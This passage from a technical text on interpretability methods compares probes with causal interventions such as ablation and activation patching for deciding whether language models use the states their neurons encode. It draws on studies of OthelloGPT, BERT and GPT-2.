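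The researchers found the same pattern in a task without arithmetic, where they could choose how many of the updates merged states. So if a probe cannot find an early state, the model may not have needed to keep it. The same would be true of a neuron test, which would also have to examine each latent step separately.

### Probing the structure of an argument

In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) used whole-vector probes to look for the structure of an argument. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Here each point is a statement, and the arrows run from premises to conclusions. In one logic puzzle, Fiona is cold, which implies that she is green, and being green implies that she is young. Green and young together imply smart, smart implies red, and green and red together imply nice.

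The researchers gave Qwen3 models the facts and rules of each puzzle, followed by only one statement from its proof. They averaged the hidden vectors over the statement's tokens and trained linear probes to predict how deep in the proof the statement was. Other probes predicted how far apart two statements were and whether an arrow joined them.

In Qwen3-14B, all three probes did best at around layer 25. The best layer was earlier for shallow statements than for deep ones, a pattern that a search for individual neurons would not easily show. The probes did much worse when the model saw the statement without the facts and rules, and shuffling the labels almost eliminated their success. As the model wrote out its reasoning, the graph the probes recovered became more accurate in attempts that ended in the right answer but changed little in the others.

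To test whether the structure affects the model's reasoning, the researchers let Qwen3-4B write 384 tokens, then slightly changed its hidden vectors so that the probes' predictions moved closer to the correct graph. They did this three times for each of 121 puzzles that the model had got wrong. Without the change, 47 of the 363 new attempts were correct. One change raised this to 63, and further changes later in the text raised it to 71 and then 73. On puzzles that the model had already solved, accuracy barely changed.

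This is some evidence that the directions matter, but the researchers compared the change only with making no change. Comparing it with a random change of the same size, or with a change toward a wrong graph, would show whether the correct structure was responsible for the improvement. They also needed the correct graph to calculate the change, so some of the improvement may come from information about the solution. The depth of "Fiona is red" describes its place in the proof, so a probe that recovers the depth doesn't show which conclusion the model has reached.

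### Othello at both levels

Researchers have used both kinds of test to examine OthelloGPT in detail. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on random games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model receives only the list of moves and learns to predict which moves are legal next.

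In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a probe with a hidden layer could recover the colour of the disc on each square, while a linear probe did much worse. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why in 2023. They replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player about to move, and linear probes then worked well.

Getting a disc's colour from its owner is another exclusive-or problem, because a probe has to combine "mine or yours" with whose turn it is. The more flexible probe could do that, so it was probably doing part of the computation itself. The hidden vector encoded the board, but as "mine or yours" rather than the colours the researchers had first tried.

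Later work added evidence that models trained on Othello represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding. The models also learned similar board features. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, edited hidden vectors along the directions that linear probes found. The model's predicted moves then matched the edited board almost perfectly, so the model seems to use this representation.

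None of this explains how the model works out the board from a list of moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a forum post, examined single neurons to find out. Neuron 421 in layer 1 is active when a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". A neuron in the previous layer suppresses neuron 421 if B4 is empty.

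The rule applies only to that part of the board, and it is sometimes wrong. The neuron responds to whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not to whose discs are there, and later layers have to correct its mistakes. The researchers' best guess was that the model computes the board state by adding up many local rules of this kind, similar to what Nikankin and colleagues concluded about arithmetic.

In the second half of the network, the researchers found 610 neurons that matched groups of board patterns with an F1 above 0.99 across 60,000 positions. The patterns in each group all make the same move legal. They had to exclude neurons that were active at every move, because these would perfectly match the group of all possible patterns. They also found "clock" neurons that depended mostly on how many moves had been played. Such a neuron could partly match "this corner is occupied" only because corners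 fill up late in the game.

Ablating the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average. In the last layer, ablating the pattern neurons there raised it by 15%, because they suppress the move even though they match the board just as closely as the earlier ones.

The probes revealed a complete board and gave researchers a way to edit it, but they did not show the unreliable rules that produce it. Testing single neurons revealed some of those rules. The probes were still needed, because a list of 610 neurons and the patterns they match would not make it obvious that the model represents a board at all. The researchers understood neuron 421 partly because the probes had already given them directions for "mine" and "yours". A follow-up post, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, combines the two methods more directly. It states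 each rule in terms of which discs the residual stream represents as "mine" or "yours", then compares a neuron's average activation when the rule is true and when it is false.

Finding local rules doesn't exclude a compact algorithm. In a comment on the 2024 post, one reader points out that a simple program for finding legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated checks if a computer ran all its checks at once. Looking at one neuron at a time could miss the short rule that generates the checks.

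OthelloGPT has to build each new board from the moves and whatever partial results the earlier layers provide, instead of updating the last finished board as a human player would. It mostly finishes its representation of the board at around layer 5, and, as Mozer and colleagues explain for transformers in general, the lower layers at a later position can't use that result.

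## Why does a match between a neuron and a state not show that the model uses it?

If a neuron matches parity on new strings, a researcher can read the parity from it, but the model's answers may not depend on that neuron. To find out whether they do, the researcher has to change the neuron's activation and see whether the answers change.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, express this distinction in probabilities. Let m be the neuron's activation, s the state and y the model's output. There is a match if knowing m changes how likely each state is:

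P(s | m) ≠ P(s)

The model uses the neuron if setting m to some other value, m′, and letting the rest of the computation run as usual changes how likely each output is:

P(y | do(m := m′)) ≠ P(y)

Here "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of observing it. To show that the model uses the neuron for parity, the researcher must also find that switching it from its "odd" value to its "even" value makes the model answer as if the parity were even. If the model writes nonsense instead, the neuron affects the output, but the model may not use it for parity.

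*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives two explanations to rule out when a probe succeeds. The model may not use the information, or the probe may have computed it from other cues. A probe on one neuron can compute very little, so the main concern here is that the model may not use the information.

### How a match can arise without use

A neuron may respond to something that usually accompanies the state. In stories where someone keeps flipping a light switch, the text may mention darkness whenever the light is off. A neuron that responds to words about darkness would then match "off", but it would also be active in a story where the light is on and it is dark outside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives a similar example, in which a probe for parts of speech may be detecting how common each word is.

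Later layers may also never use the neuron's output. Suppose a model answers a parity question by counting all the 1s at once from the position where it writes its answer. A neuron could still match the running parity at every earlier digit. If no attention head reads that information, changing the neuron at those digits won't affect the answer.

A later neuron may cancel the output of the neuron that matches the state. Suppose neuron A has activation m ≥ 0 and adds mv to the residual stream, where v is a unit vector and nothing else in the stream has a component along v. A ReLU neuron B in the next layer has input weights v and value vector −v, so its activation is also m and it adds −mv. The two contributions sum to zero for every value of m. Unless another component reads the stream between the two layers, changing A's activation has no effect on the model's output.

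Finally, the model may use the neuron for a different task. Straight quotation marks alternately open and close quotations, so a word is inside a quotation if the number of marks before it is odd. A neuron that matches this state might make informal words more likely, because people speak less formally than they write. The model could predict when the quotation closes by other means. Changing the neuron would then affect the model's word choice but not its punctuation.

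### Properties that training did not require

Models can encode information that their training gave them no reason to use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this by making a property useless during training and then probing for it. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither.

The researchers started with 392,702 sentence pairs and kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help a model choose an answer. They made similar sets in which every subject or every object was singular. For comparison, they trained other models on samples of the original set the same size as the filtered sets.

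They then gave the trained models new sentences in which the property did vary, and trained a probe with a hidden layer to recover that property from the sentence vectors. The table shows the probe's accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its hidden vectors over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Pre-trained word vectors, property varied in training | Pre-trained word vectors, property fixed | Random word vectors, property varied in training | Random word vectors, property fixed |
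|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Fixing the property made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy. Accuracy fell when the researchers started the models with random word vectors instead of pre-trained ones, so much of the information had come from the pre-trained vectors. Even with random vectors, the probe did better than guessing, and equally well whether or not the property had varied. The ordinary models may still have used tense, but the probe's accuracy doesn't indicate whether they needed it.

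In a second experiment, a model had to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted a c at a random position in half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect whether a string contained one, with accuracy well above chance.

Whether a c has appeared so far is a simple state. It starts as "no", changes to "yes" at the first c and stays there. The network retained this state even though it was irrelevant to its task. When the researchers tried networks with between 10 and 600 units, the probe did worse on the smaller ones, although these did the main task just as well. Spare capacity may therefore be part of the reason the network retained the state. A large language model has far more units than these networks, but it also has far more to encode.

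These were recurrent networks, which update a vector with each new letter, so the vector can easily retain information about a c. The probes also read whole vectors, so we can't tell how often a single neuron would match a state the model doesn't need.

### Removing a property from the whole vector

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses a property by removing it from BERT's hidden vectors and checking whether BERT still predicted words as well as before. To remove the property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, deleted the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always giving the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

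The table shows four of the six properties tested in the last layer. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy starts high.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
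| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could recover phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal, though six is very few for a correlation.

The model may have used the phrase boundaries earlier. When the researchers hid the words BERT had to predict and removed the boundaries from middle layers, accuracy did fall slightly. Information stays in the residual stream after its last use unless something erases or overwrites it, so a probe in a late layer could find a state that only earlier layers used.

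The large effects in this study are less reliable than its finding of no effect for phrase boundaries. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. With a finer set of 45 parts of speech, the original method deleted up to 765 directions from a 768-dimensional vector, which left little information of any kind.

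A gentler method, which removes one direction per part of speech, reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. So BERT's predictions do depend on parts of speech, but less than the original figure of 12.3% suggested. The researchers didn't have the data to repeat the test for phrase boundaries, but the harsher method did no harm there, so a gentler one probably wouldn't either.

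### A state decoded from a direction with no effect

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a similar gap in a task much closer to state tracking. A small transformer read symbols produced by a process with three hidden states. The symbols don't fully reveal the current state, so the best predictor has to keep updating the probability of each state. A linear probe recovered these probabilities almost perfectly, but changing the model's activations along the probe's directions barely changed the model's predictions.

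The reason lies in how linear regression sets its weights. If we describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

w = covariance with the state / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights, which an ordinary probe sets to zero. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the state, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe relies mostly on a direction that hardly varies. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01.

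In the trained transformer, a single direction with almost no variance had 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. When the researchers chose the penalty that worked best for interventions, the probe's squared error in decoding became about 40 times larger, but the error when they used it to steer the model's predictions became about 110 times smaller. Testing on held-out data didn't reveal the problem, because the ordinary probe decoded better there too.

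A probe on one neuron can't combine many faint signals, but it can still detect one. If a neuron's activation is 0.501 for "odd" and 0.500 for "even", it matches parity perfectly, yet what it adds to the residual stream differs between the two by only a thousandth of its value vector. A researcher who rescales activations before scoring them would rate this neuron as highly as one whose activations are 5 and 0.

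### Do the units that match best matter most?

Antverg and Belinkov made this comparison for single units. Their units were the 768 hidden-vector dimensions of multilingual BERT, not feed-forward neurons. They studied grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, and ranked the dimensions in three ways:

- Linear ranks them by the size of their weights in a linear probe.
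- Gaussian adds one dimension at a time, choosing whichever most helps a classifier that assumes the values follow a bell curve.
- Probeless ranks them by the difference between their average values for each label, without training a probe.

Researchers usually judge a ranking by a probe's accuracy on the top-ranked dimensions. To check whether this is a fair test, Antverg and Belinkov tried the linear and Gaussian classifiers with all three rankings, their reverses, and a random order. In almost half of the combinations, the top-ranked dimensions always did better than random ones, which did better than the bottom-ranked ones.

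In many of the others, once there were enough dimensions, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even bottom-ranked dimensions than the linear classifier did with its own top-ranked ones. In the rest, the Gaussian classifier failed and the linear one was more accurate despite a poor ranking. A good classifier can therefore reach high accuracy even with a bad ranking. The Gaussian classifier also did relatively well on control tasks with random labels, so some of its accuracy probably came from memorising words.

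The researchers then stopped using the probes and changed the top-ranked dimensions in English, Spanish and French. They counted a change as successful if it altered only the attribute, for example turning "sleeps" into "slept". Setting dimensions to zero rarely succeeded. In layer 2, they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 dimensions without causing more errors.

Shifting each dimension from its average for one label toward its average for another worked better, using shifts of up to eight times the difference between the two averages. The table shows the share of successful changes in layer 2 at the point where changing more dimensions stopped helping, with the number of dimensions in brackets.

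| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

The Gaussian ranking was the best for decoding from a small number of dimensions, but the worst for changing the model's output. Probeless was usually worse than the other two for decoding, but in most cases it changed the output more successfully and with fewer dimensions. The researchers conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but is not the same.

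However, this intervention may favour Probeless, because it moves each dimension in proportion to the difference between the averages, and Probeless selects the dimensions where that difference is largest. Linear may benefit too, because the dimensions it selects usually overlap more with Probeless's than Gaussian's do. When the researchers zeroed the dimensions instead, no ranking was clearly better than the others. The results show that a ranking can do well for decoding and badly for this intervention, but they are weaker evidence about which ranking finds the dimensions the model uses.

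Probeless may also have a real advantage. When λ is very large in the formula that Emneby and colleagues use, each dimension's weight becomes proportional to its covariance with the label. For a yes-or-no label, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the two classes' averages, which is what Probeless measures. Like a penalised probe, Probeless therefore gives little weight to dimensions that hardly vary.

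### How far this applies to feed-forward neurons

The numbers may not carry over to feed-forward neurons. Zeroing a hidden-vector dimension removes what all the earlier layers contributed to it, whereas ablating a feed-forward neuron removes only that neuron's contribution. A property may also be spread more evenly over dimensions than over neurons, because the model's architecture makes a single dimension less likely to have its own meaning. That could explain why zeroing hundreds of dimensions had so little effect.

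A feed-forward neuron can match a state even when the model makes little use of that neuron. For example, Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons that matched gender and occupation, with little effect. Naganna and colleagues instead chose arithmetic neurons by their effect on the answer, but they describe even these as necessary and sufficient only within the late feed-forward layers, with attention and the earlier layers left intact.

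A comparable test for parity would rank a model's feed-forward neurons by how well they match the state, rank them again by how much changing them affects the answer, and compare the two rankings.

### The case for probing

Defenders of probing see it as a first step. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model can't use information its representation doesn't contain, so if a property can't be decoded, there is no need to test whether the model uses it. This argument depends on how the model encodes the property, since a neuron from which parity can't be decoded on its own may still help to decode it when combined with another neuron. Within that limit, Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one.

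Probing also narrows the search. The neurons of GPT-2 small form about 680 million pairs, far too many to ablate each in turn. The 100 neurons that best match a state form only 4,950 pairs.

Starting with the best matches makes sense only if the model is more likely to use them than other neurons. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using SAE features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as the model answered "True" or "False" to factual statements. They ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, about 20 times as many as expected by chance.

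Ablating 16 features that ranked highly both on the probe's list and on the list of features to which the answer was most sensitive changed 13% of the answers. Ablating 16 that only the probe ranked highly changed 6%, and ablating random ones changed 1%. On held-out statements, the gap between the first two groups was smaller, at 12% and 8.5%. Features that only the probe ranked highly therefore had more effect than random ones, but the probe's top 100 included only 12 of the 100 features to which the answer was most sensitive.

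Antverg and Belinkov's results also support starting with a probe. Shifting the top-ranked dimensions changed the output more successfully than shifting random or bottom-ranked ones, whichever ranking they used. For some purposes, such as reading a model's running total to check it, a reliable match is enough, whether or not the model uses the information.

### What a match lets a researcher claim

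Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often present correlations as if they were evidence about causes. In their example, a probe can show that a model's refusal to answer is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes the refusal. An intervention can show that changing the layer changes how often the model refuses under the tested conditions, but it can't rule out other mechanisms or establish that the same will happen with new kinds of prompt.

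For a parity neuron, a match therefore shows only that its activation correlates with the parity on the strings tested. If changing the neuron's activation also changes the answer in the right way, the model uses the neuron on those strings. That still wouldn't show that the model carries the parity from one step to the next.

*Language Unalignability* (2026) suggests measuring the gap between how well a neuron matches a state and how much effect the neuron has. It scales the probe's accuracy above chance and the effect of an intervention from 0 to 1, then subtracts the effect from the accuracy. A neuron that matched parity perfectly but had no effect would score 1. The score depends on how a researcher scales the effect, and a different intervention could give a different score.

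Some recent papers limit their claims in this way. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a probe that detects when an earlier result in a chain of reasoning has been corrupted. After the researchers replaced the corrupted result, the probe detected an error in 32–39% of cases, down from 96–100%, but the model's accuracy did not rise in proportion. They claim only that the error is decodable, because they changed the text of the reasoning and not the activations that the probe reads.

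## Which interventions can show that a neuron is used, and how can they mislead?

The four main ways to change a neuron's activation are to set it to zero, set it to its average, replace it with its value from another prompt, and scale it up or down. These interventions support different claims, and all of them can mislead.

### Four ways to change an activation

Let S be a score for the model's answer, such as the correct answer's logit minus the logit of the best alternative. Let m be the neuron's activation, and let S(m := c) be the score after a researcher sets m to c.

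| Intervention | Effect | What a large effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | S(m := 0) − S | The neuron's output is necessary |
| Mean ablation | S(m := m̄) − S | The variation in its activation is necessary |
| Activation patching | S(m := m′) − S | Its activation is sufficient to change the answer |
| Steering | S(m := αm) − S | It is able to influence the answer |

Here m̄ is the neuron's average activation, m′ is its activation on another prompt, and α is a number the researcher chooses. Each intervention changes the layer's output by (c − m)v, where v is the neuron's value vector, and this change affects later layers.

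Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every input. It carries no information, but the later layers have learned to work with the constant 5v that it adds, so zero ablation could ruin the model's answers. Mean ablation would change nothing here, but it can set other neurons to values they don't normally take. If a neuron's activation is 4 for "odd" and 0 for "even", and both are equally common, mean ablation sets it to 2, which neither state produces.

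Patching replaces a neuron's activation with one it has on another input. If the answer changes as expected, the new activation is sufficient to change it, given everything else in the prompt. The arithmetic studies tested sufficiency by keeping a set of neurons and setting the rest to their average activations. Steering often uses activations far larger than any the neuron normally has, so it supports only the weakest claim. Scaling an activation of zero has no effect, so researchers sometimes add a fixed amount instead.

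### Swapping one state for another

To see what patching can reveal about a state, suppose a model reads a series of turns of the three-position dial and predicts the dial's position after each one, without reading its own predictions. We give it two prompts that differ only in the first turn.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, input | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt A, state | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
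| Prompt B, input | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt B, state | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

After turn 2, the dial is at 1 in prompt A and at 2 in prompt B. A researcher runs the model on prompt A, but replaces the activations of the suspected state neurons at turn 2 with those from prompt B. The predictions from turn 2 onwards could then be:

- **1, 2, 1.** The swap has no effect. The model may not use these neurons, or it may have other copies of the state.
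- **2, 2, 1.** The neurons affect the prediction at turn 2, but the model doesn't use them to work out later states.
- **2, 0, 2.** The model now continues as if the dial had been at 2, so it seems to use the neurons' state to compute the next ones.

Both prompts have the same input at turn 2, so a neuron that only detects the current input would have the same activation in both, and swapping that activation would have no effect. With longer prompts, the researcher can also swap activations between two prompts that reach the same state through different sequences of inputs, which should leave the predictions unchanged.

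A general fall in accuracy would be much weaker evidence, because damage to almost any important part of the model can make its answers wrong. Here we can predict which wrong answers the model should give. A model that guessed at random would produce 2, 0, 2 only once in 27 attempts. With parity, guessing would reduce accuracy to about 50%, while a successful swap should make nearly every answer wrong for the original prompt.

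If the model writes out its states, a change in the later states is less informative, because the swap may make the model write "2" and then compute the next state from that token. To test whether the model also carries the state internally, the researcher has to put the original "1" back into the text and check whether the later states still change. Swapping neurons in the last layer can't change them in this test, because those neurons affect later positions only through the token the model writes.

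The researcher also needs to compare the suspected neurons with random ones, because any large enough change to the residual stream might alter the answer. The random set should contain the same number of neurons, from the same layer and position. Swapping them should also change the layer's output by a similar amount, where that change is the sum of (m′ − m)v over the neurons. Without this last condition, the comparison would be too easy to pass, because many neurons have almost the same activation on both prompts.

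### When a neuron that matters seems not to

Suppose two neurons each add 1 to the logit for "odd", and the model answers "odd" whenever the total is above 0.5. Removing either neuron leaves a total of 1, so neither seems necessary, although the model uses both. Replacing one neuron's activation with its value from another state has a similar problem, because the other neuron still indicates the original state. A researcher who suspects a group of neurons should therefore change the whole group together as well as each neuron alone.

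Later layers can also make up for a part that a researcher removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs recorded on 15 other prompts, and compared two measures:

- The **direct effect** is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token.
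- The **total effect** is how much that logit changes when the researcher ablates the layer and lets later layers react.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although we would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also removes information that later layers might need. After attention layer 18 was ablated on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 raised the preferred token's logit more than usual. Some late feed-forward layers normally lower this logit, and they lowered it less after an attention layer was ablated.

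These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. They were also fairly predictable. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated. The researchers named this the "Hydra effect", after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can't be the cause because the model was trained without it.

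Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation on ordinary text when they ablated single attention heads. They calculated

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, in which case the model did better without the head.

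Part of this repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If r is the old divisor divided by the new one,

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

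Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and r is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, which is less than half the loss of 0.5 expected from the direct effect alone. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they don't consider the figure precise. Zero ablation can have an especially strong effect on the divisor, so they recommend avoiding it or holding the divisor at its original value.

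They also found feed-forward neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the final-layer neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons that compensated varied between prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

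Neither study removed single feed-forward neurons, so we can't assume that later layers compensate for their removal to the same extent. Both studies found that compensation was usually incomplete, which means ablation can still identify many important components.

A researcher can prevent compensation by holding later components at their original activations and measuring only the direct effect. If a neuron has a substantial direct effect but little total effect, the model uses it, but later components can compensate for its loss. However, this measurement would miss a state neuron in a middle layer whose output matters only because later layers combine it with the next input.

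Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the two additions tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite).

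The researchers scaled the first layer's contribution to the second layer's input to test whether the second layer was reacting to the first. Doubling the contribution made the second layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the second layer sometimes added something similar to what was missing, mostly early in the model. The second layer also almost completely reversed some directions while reinforcing others.

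The effect of a state neuron's output may therefore depend on the direction it writes to. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that these corrections could partly explain why steering sometimes requires activations up to ten times larger than any normally observed, but they did not test this. Even if the model normally uses a neuron, steering it could have only a modest effect because the next layer reverses the change.

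### When the intervention creates the effect

Ablation can also make an unimportant neuron seem important. Rushing and Nanda point out that it may produce a set of activations that no input could produce, so the model wasn't trained on it. Patching reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In the dial example, each copied activation occurs naturally in prompt B, but some of the model's other activations still reflect prompt A, and the two sets may never occur together naturally.

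Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a more specific problem with patching along a direction that combines several neurons. Suppose a layer's activations are a = (1, 0) in state A and b = (−1, 0) in state B. Later layers ignore the first coordinate and read only the second, which is always 0, so this layer has no influence on the answer. The researcher now patches from A into B along the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2, which means replacing only the part of b that lies along d:

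patched activation = b + (a·d − b·d)d

Since a·d is 1/√2 and b·d is −1/√2, the difference is √2 and the result is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, a value it never normally takes, and the later layers respond to it. The answer may change to the one state A implies, even though the model never uses this layer to represent the state.

The first coordinate is disconnected, because it differs between the states but affects nothing. The second is dormant, because it could affect the answer but never varies. The diagonal combines the two, so patching along it uses the difference in the disconnected coordinate to activate the dormant one. Patching either coordinate alone would have no effect, and neither would replacing the whole vector, which would give (1, 0).

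Makelov and colleagues found an example of this in GPT-2 small. The model completed sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the answer should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses the order in which the two names first appear, and that the feed-forward layer studied here contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in that layer to change the answer as much as possible when patched. For comparison, they trained another in the residual stream, where they had good reason to think the model represents the order. The table shows how much of the logit gap between the right and wrong names each patch removed, and how often it changed the answer.

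| What the researchers patched | Gap removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

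Replacing the feed-forward layer's activations along the direction removed almost half of the gap, but replacing all of the layer's activations slightly increased it. The disconnected part of the direction can be large because the layer compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, leaving at least 2,304 dimensions that can't affect its output. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so finding one is weak evidence about what the layer learned.

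Patching a single neuron can mislead in the same way as patching a diagonal direction, because another neuron may normally cancel its effect. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 in state A and 0 in state B, and their value vectors are v and −v. Their outputs always cancel, but patching only the first from A into B adds v to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recognise that such cancellation would also explain their results, but think near-perfect cancellation is unlikely to be common. Patching the whole layer is a useful check. If patching one neuron changes the answer but patching the whole layer doesn't, other neurons may normally cancel that neuron's effect.

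### Is the patching illusion really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, don't accept that these cases are illusions. They argue that a direction with a disconnected part is an ordinary feature of distributed representations, and that removing this part isn't a reliable test. Their main example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used. It turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 to get the output:

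0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x

Only the third activation carries x to the output, so it should pass any sensible test. Wu and colleagues split this unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1, patching the full direction gave an output of 5. Patching only the remainder gave 1.8, which removed 80% of the effect, so the test would wrongly classify the unit as an illusion.

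The size of this loss depends on scaling. The remainder is shorter than the original direction, and if we rescale it to length one, patching along it gives 5 again. The same happens with the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory in this network, so the test can't distinguish the two directions after rescaling. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can fail, but not quite for the reason they give, since they expect rescaling to increase the loss and here it reduces it. Since the third unit is a single neuron, removing the disconnected part is also a doubtful way to check a single-neuron patch.

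The other main disagreement is about the 4.2% of answers that changed in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues prefer interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. They consider 4% a failure to find anything. They also point out that a patch could remove about half of a very small gap with almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

In this task, however, the original gap averaged about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Removing 46.7% of that gap would reduce the odds to about 6.5 to 1, a considerable change for one layer even if it rarely changes the answer. A study of state neurons would do well to report both the change in the logit gap and how often the answer changes.

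### Changing an answer doesn't locate the information

Even an intervention that works perfectly may not show where the model stores something. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examined this for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. It first used causal tracing to estimate where the model stored each fact. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

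The researchers also edited the weights of one feed-forward layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. If causal tracing identifies where a fact is stored, edits should work better in layers where restoring the activations does more to recover the correct answer. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

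The edits' average score was above 96% of the maximum in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left to explain. That success is a reason for caution, since it is implausible that every fact was stored in all of those layers. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that such edits have nearly the same effect as changing activations along one direction, so an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

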